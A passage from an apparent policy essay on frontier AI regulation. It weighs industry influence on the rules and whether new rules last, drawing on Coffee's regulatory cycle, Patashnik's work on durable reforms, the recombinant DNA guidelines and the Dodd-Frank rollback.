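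Campaign spending also supports the objection. In August 2025 investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments to back candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Choosing him warned other state legislators that sponsoring a frontier AI bill could bring them well-funded opposition. But some of the fund's advertising attacked his former employer's work for the immigration authorities instead of his AI law, presumably because strategists doubted that voters would punish a candidate for regulating AI.

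Disagreement within the industry weakens the objection about industry influence. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the testing centre more money and support, while its president was paying for the campaign against strict rules. Smaller developers fear that the large ones are designing a system that will keep smaller companies out. Industry influence therefore predicts that companies will shape the rules, but not which rules will result. It also doesn't easily explain why the government took Anthropic's best models off the market in June against the company's wishes, although Anthropic's poor relations with the administration might explain that decision.

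The objection is stronger if it rests on the companies' knowledge rather than their money. Officials learned about Mythos from Anthropic and about the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards from Amazon. The state laws mostly require what the leading developers were already doing. A government whose $10 million testing centre has no permanent director has to rely on the companies for its facts, even if they donate nothing. Treasury officials in the 1970s, by contrast, had their own model of the economy, though it was wrong.

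This version seems largely right. It is mostly compatible with Hall's account and explains why the middle of his sequence is missing. The technology advisers of 2025 lost authority, but no independent body knew enough to take it over, so much of it went to the companies by default. The two explanations would diverge if the leading developers agreed on a binding rule and the government refused it. That may be happening now. On 2 December, three of them asked for strict limits. If they meant it and Congress still passes nothing, company influence is weaker than its critics think, at least when the companies are asking for more regulation.

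## Whether new rules last

If Congress passed the strict limits that three leading developers want, a later Congress could repeal them. Governments have abandoned some rules within months and kept others for half a century, so a new law is weak evidence of a lasting shift until an attempt to undo it has failed.

### Why rules weaken after a crisis

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that financial regulation tightens after a crash and loosens as public attention fades, a cycle he calls the regulatory sine curve. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) follows the economist Mancur Olson in attributing the cycle to the same imbalance that delays safety rules before a disaster: the few firms that pay for a rule organise better than the many people it helps. After a crash, investors are angry enough for an ambitious politician to bring them together, and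 Congress passes a strict law. The anger then fades, while the banks' lobbyists keep working. Regulators write vague rules to carry out the law and enforce them half-heartedly, and eventually Congress weakens the law.

*The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) traces the pattern of loosening rules adopted after a crash back to 1720, when shares in the South Sea Company crashed and Parliament banned companies from forming without a royal charter. The ban lasted until railway promoters needed to raise huge sums. American laws passed after the crash of 1929 remained largely unchanged until the 1980s. The retreat from the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 crisis, began after only a few years.

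Coffee thinks the cycle sped up partly because people in 2008 had only a vague idea of who was to blame. Banks also had a good argument, since looser rules make loans easier to get, which nearly everyone likes. Systemic risk is the danger that one big failure brings down other firms, and Coffee calls preventing it a "political orphan". Even groups that usually speak for investors may side with the banks when jobs and credit are at stake.

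Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, puts more of the blame on the law itself. Her paper *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass* attributes the act's costly implementation to its political origins. If legislators write bad laws in a panic, loosening them later is a repair. Coffee partly agrees. He accepts that an audit requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 cost small companies too much, and that regulators and Congress were right to trim it. So the curve alone can't show whether a particular rollback is a mistake. The curve is also hard to refute, because Coffee allows the downswing to take anything from a few years to a century.

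### Why some reforms survive

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik examines what happened to reforms after they passed with sweeping support. He concludes that lasting reforms destroy the old community of insiders around a policy and change the politics that follow.

When the US Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also scheduled the end of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had protected them from competition. Airlines reorganised, merged or went under, and returning to the old system would have been very expensive for the survivors. By contrast, when Congress closed many tax loopholes in 1986, it left its own procedures for writing tax bills unchanged. Lobbyists went back to the same committees, and the loopholes returned.

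Patashnik and Zelizer argue in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that a reform is more likely to last if it gives people something they would miss, changes how they see the policy and themselves, or creates institutions able to carry it out. Social Security, the American state pension, nearly failed to do the first. Workers started paying for it in 1937, but retirement benefits were not due until 1942. In 1939 Congress brought the first payments forward to 1940 and extended benefits to survivors, which created recipients who would defend the programme.

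In statistical studies, a federal spending programme has about a 1 per cent chance of ending in each of its first ten years, and the risk rises when a later Congress differs in party from the one that created the programme. Congress also amends laws more often if many members voted against them. A frontier AI law with sponsors from both parties, like the FRONTIER Act, would therefore have somewhat better odds of lasting than one that passed on a party-line vote.

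Safety rules are a hard case for this theory, because their benefits are spread thinly and few people know that a rule saved them from a bank failure or a dangerous drug. Patashnik and Zelizer find that such rules can still last, as the Clean Air Act has, usually because an institution or a group of service providers gains a reason to protect them. The drug law of 1962 probably lasted for similar reasons, since a company that had paid for clinical trials had little to gain from letting its rivals skip them.

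### Recombinant DNA, 1976 to 1982

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what is called recombinant DNA. They worried that they might turn a harmless gut bacterium into the cause of an epidemic, so they paused some experiments and met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to agree on precautions. On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines that banned some experiments and assigned others to one of four levels of laboratory containment, the highest of which required airlocks and protective clothing. At first the guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding. Other federal agencies then adopted them, and most companies complied voluntarily.

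Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH at the time, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain, could cause an epidemic. NIH had also included no procedure for changing the guidelines, and they barely changed for two and a half years while scientists, environmental groups and government lawyers argued.

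NIH then loosened them in stages. Most of the dates and provisions come from Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress:

- In January 1979 a new version took effect that exempted many experiments and lowered containment for others. It also set up a procedure for revision, with public notice and open meetings. NIH had just added fourteen members to its advisory committee, six of whom were not biologists.
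- In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment level for many experiments with K-12, which about 80 per cent of studies used. Many researchers now had to notify only a local committee.
- In November 1980 it lowered containment further and simplified the paperwork again.
- In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts.
- In April 1982 it issued a further revision, but the guidelines stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH funding, and certain experiments still needed review beforehand.

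The last step followed a dispute over whether the guidelines should be compulsory. In 1981 the committee's agenda included a proposal by two scientists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, to turn them into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group disagreed, and in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for the compulsory version.

The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes the easing of the rules to the lack of harmful side effects from experiments with *E. coli*. The library is part of NIH, so this is close to an official history. But the containment rules might have been the reason nothing went wrong. Better evidence came from a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, where specialists pooled what they knew about the bacteria. They could judge whether the K-12 strain would be dangerous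 if it escaped, which doesn't depend on containment.

Susan Wright, a historian of science, rejects the official account. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), she argues that the interests of governments, companies, scientists and parts of the public settled the issue, while the technical problems remained unresolved. Part of this is well supported. Scientists appealed strongly to Congress against regulation, and none of the dozen or so bills on recombinant DNA became law. Drug companies could also see the commercial promise. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the 1978 revision moved the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions, which is a bigger change than lowering the containment level.

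Scientists had an interest in the looser rules they pushed for, but the changes they got followed the evidence fairly closely, since the biggest exemptions went to the best-understood organism. The committee also refused to make the rules voluntary when prominent scientists asked.

The framework has lasted fifty years. NIH (2019) stopped registering gene therapy trials because other regulators already collected the information. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) instead proposes replacing the guidelines with a broader policy that covers all biohazards, including natural germs, while removing paperwork for low-risk work. Each institution would also need NIH to approve a written assurance of compliance, valid for four years, according to a summary table from NIH (2026).

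### Dodd-Frank, 2010 to 2018

The Dodd-Frank Act placed every bank with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. These banks had to hold more capital and pass stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe downturn. The Act's Volcker Rule barred banks from trading securities for their own profit. The Act also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its budget from the Federal Reserve instead of Congress. Section 956 required regulators to curb bonuses that encourage reckless risks.

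Patashnik and Zelizer doubted in 2013 that the Dodd-Frank Act would change the financial industry. Congress had left regulators to write most of the details, and 488 companies and groups reported lobbying on them in the first three months of 2011. By September 2013, regulators had missed 61 per cent of the 280 deadlines that had passed. Patashnik and Zelizer wrote that the industry appeared to want the law weakened rather than repealed, because full repeal would create uncertainty.

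In May 2018, President Trump signed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, which had passed the Senate by 67 votes to 31 and the House by 258 to 159. It raised Dodd-Frank's threshold for automatic strict supervision in stages from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, which released about two dozen banks, though the Federal Reserve could still apply the standards to banks above $100 billion. It also exempted banks below $10 billion from the Volcker Rule. The House had wanted to repeal that rule, but the Senate didn't agree. The fundamental parts of the Dodd-Frank rules survived, according to a lawyers' summary, *"Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act" is Enacted* (Woodall, Eitel and colleagues, 2018).

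According to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act* (2018), some observers thought the original rules had overcorrected, while opponents of the 2018 law thought Congress was weakening important protections to benefit large and profitable banks. Coffee thought a threshold of $50 billion was probably too low and one of $250 billion possibly too high. He pointed out that Countrywide, the mortgage lender whose loans helped start the crisis, would have fallen between the two.

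Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, also fell between the old and new thresholds. It failed in March 2023. That April, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, concluded that the looser approach after 2018 had impeded supervision. He also found that supervisors had noticed some of the bank's problems but acted too slowly, so the old threshold might not have saved it.

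Section 956 is a much clearer case of lobbying. Regulators proposed bonus rules in 2011 and again in 2016, the industry resisted both times, and the Trump administration shelved the project. The rules never took effect, so nobody could have learned from experience that they were a mistake.

Besides lobbying, regulators' own beliefs affect whether rules last, since regulators need little persuasion to relax a rule they never believed in. *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation* (James 2022) compares American rules for banks with those for asset managers between 2008 and 2018, and attributes the differences in strictness to regulators' ideas about what regulation is for and their concern for their reputations.

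### Telling learning from lobbying

Officials give the same explanation for both kinds of reversal, that the old rule was stricter than necessary. The most useful evidence for telling them apart is what officials learned between writing the rule and loosening it, and whether they could have learned the opposite. Infection specialists at Falmouth might have concluded that K-12 was dangerous. Bankers who complained about the cost of stress tests gave regulators real information about cost, but not about how likely a bank is to fail.

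The size of a rule change should also match the evidence for it. NIH exempted the strain it had good reason to think harmless and kept restrictions on riskier work. Congress raised the bank threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion, although agreement that $50 billion was too low wasn't evidence that $250 billion was right.

It also matters whether anyone can still notice a mistake after a government relaxes a rule. The DNA committee went on meeting in public, and NIH kept its power to tighten the rules. The 2018 law kept part of that protection by letting the Federal Reserve bring mid-sized banks back under the stricter rules. A government that stops collecting information when it drops a rule loses its means of finding out whether dropping it was right.

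The timing of a rollback is weaker evidence of why it happened than testimony from people with nothing to gain. A rollback soon after an election suggests politics, but new officials sometimes act on findings that their predecessors ignored. Coffee wanted tough rules and still thought the original bank threshold was too low, so his view is stronger evidence than a banker's.

By these standards, few AI reversals look like learning from experience. Trump cancelled Biden's reporting duty before officials had much information from it, and Colorado's first law never took effect, so neither produced evidence that could test its critics' arguments. The EU said it delayed its high-risk rules because technical standards were late, which outsiders can check. The Commerce Department never published its reasons for lifting its June export ban, so nobody outside government can check them.

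### How easily each AI measure could go

A measure's legal form affects how long it is likely to last, whatever officials think of it.

| Legal form | AI example | Who can undo it | How quickly | Who would object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Testing agreements; the September accord | Any party can walk away | At once | The other parties and safety groups, with little legal recourse |
| Executive order | Order 14409 | The president; a court can block it | The same day | Officials running the programme; companies that like a predictable process |
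| Company-specific directive | The June export ban on Anthropic's models | The department that issued it, or a court | Days: the June ban lasted 18 | Some security officials; the company would be relieved |
| State statute | The California, New York and Illinois laws | The legislature and governor; Congress, by preemption; a court | Weeks if leaders agree: Colorado took two from bill to signature | Sponsors, the attorney general, safety groups, auditors in Illinois; for preemption, states of both parties |
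| Federal statute | None yet; the FRONTIER Act would be one | Congress and the president, usually with 60 votes in the Senate; a court | Usually years: eight for Dodd-Frank's main rollback | The regulator, auditors, sponsors, companies that had already paid to comply |
| EU regulation | The AI Act | Parliament and member states, on a Commission proposal; the EU's top court | About six months to agree a delay; probably years to repeal | Members of Parliament, some governments, the AI Office, campaigners |

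The table covers formal repeal, but officials can make a statute ineffective much sooner. Mick Mulvaney, whom Trump put in charge of the consumer bureau, had once called it a "sick, sad joke". Coffee judged in 2018 that the bureau was in a deep freeze, although its statute was still in force. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, because a commerce secretary who disliked the power to suspend a model could decline to use it.

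Coffee proposed a remedy for this in finance. Congress would create a small expert board, funded by banks, that would choose its own new members. It could publicly criticise any loosening of the rules and perhaps delay it for up to a year. But a board that picks its own successors could defend a bad rule as stubbornly as a good one. Without something similar, the main defenders of a frontier AI law would be the people it employs. Licensed auditors would earn their living from it, and New York's new office will have staff and income from developers. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, so if the legislature wanted to drop them before then, there would be few auditors to object.

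The EU case partly contradicts Coffee. He thought Brussels was well insulated because no single party or election controls it, but within about six months of the Commission's proposal, negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk AI rules. He did allow that Europe might only be at an earlier point in the cycle. The agreement changed deadlines, however, and left in place the European AI Office, its power to withdraw a model and the duties on frontier developers.

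Partial reversals of this kind are normal within a real shift. NIH dropped most of its restrictions on ordinary experiments but kept a compulsory system. Congress moved the bank threshold but kept the supervision of banks above it. In Hall's terms, both mostly changed the settings, although the 1978 DNA revision went further by shifting the burden of proof. A government that trims a rule but keeps the duty, the enforcing body and the power to tighten again has not returned to its old approach.

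The American federal reversals are different because the only measures that had bound a developer, Biden's reporting duty and the June ban, both disappeared completely. The testing centre survived the repeal of the order behind it, as Patashnik's argument about institutions would suggest, but it can't compel anyone. The federal government therefore has no binding rule on frontier models left to trim, so its withdrawals can't count as the ordinary trimming of an established regime.

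Reversed orders don't prove that officials' goals never changed. A president who had become seriously worried about frontier AI might still start with orders and directives, because Congress is slow. A statute would make the next reversal easier to interpret. Developers will probably ask for a higher compute threshold within a few years of any law, as the cost of computing falls. If testers had found models of that size harmless, raising the threshold would resemble the K-12 exemption of 1981. If the main evidence was complaints from companies just above the threshold, it would be more like the 2018 change.
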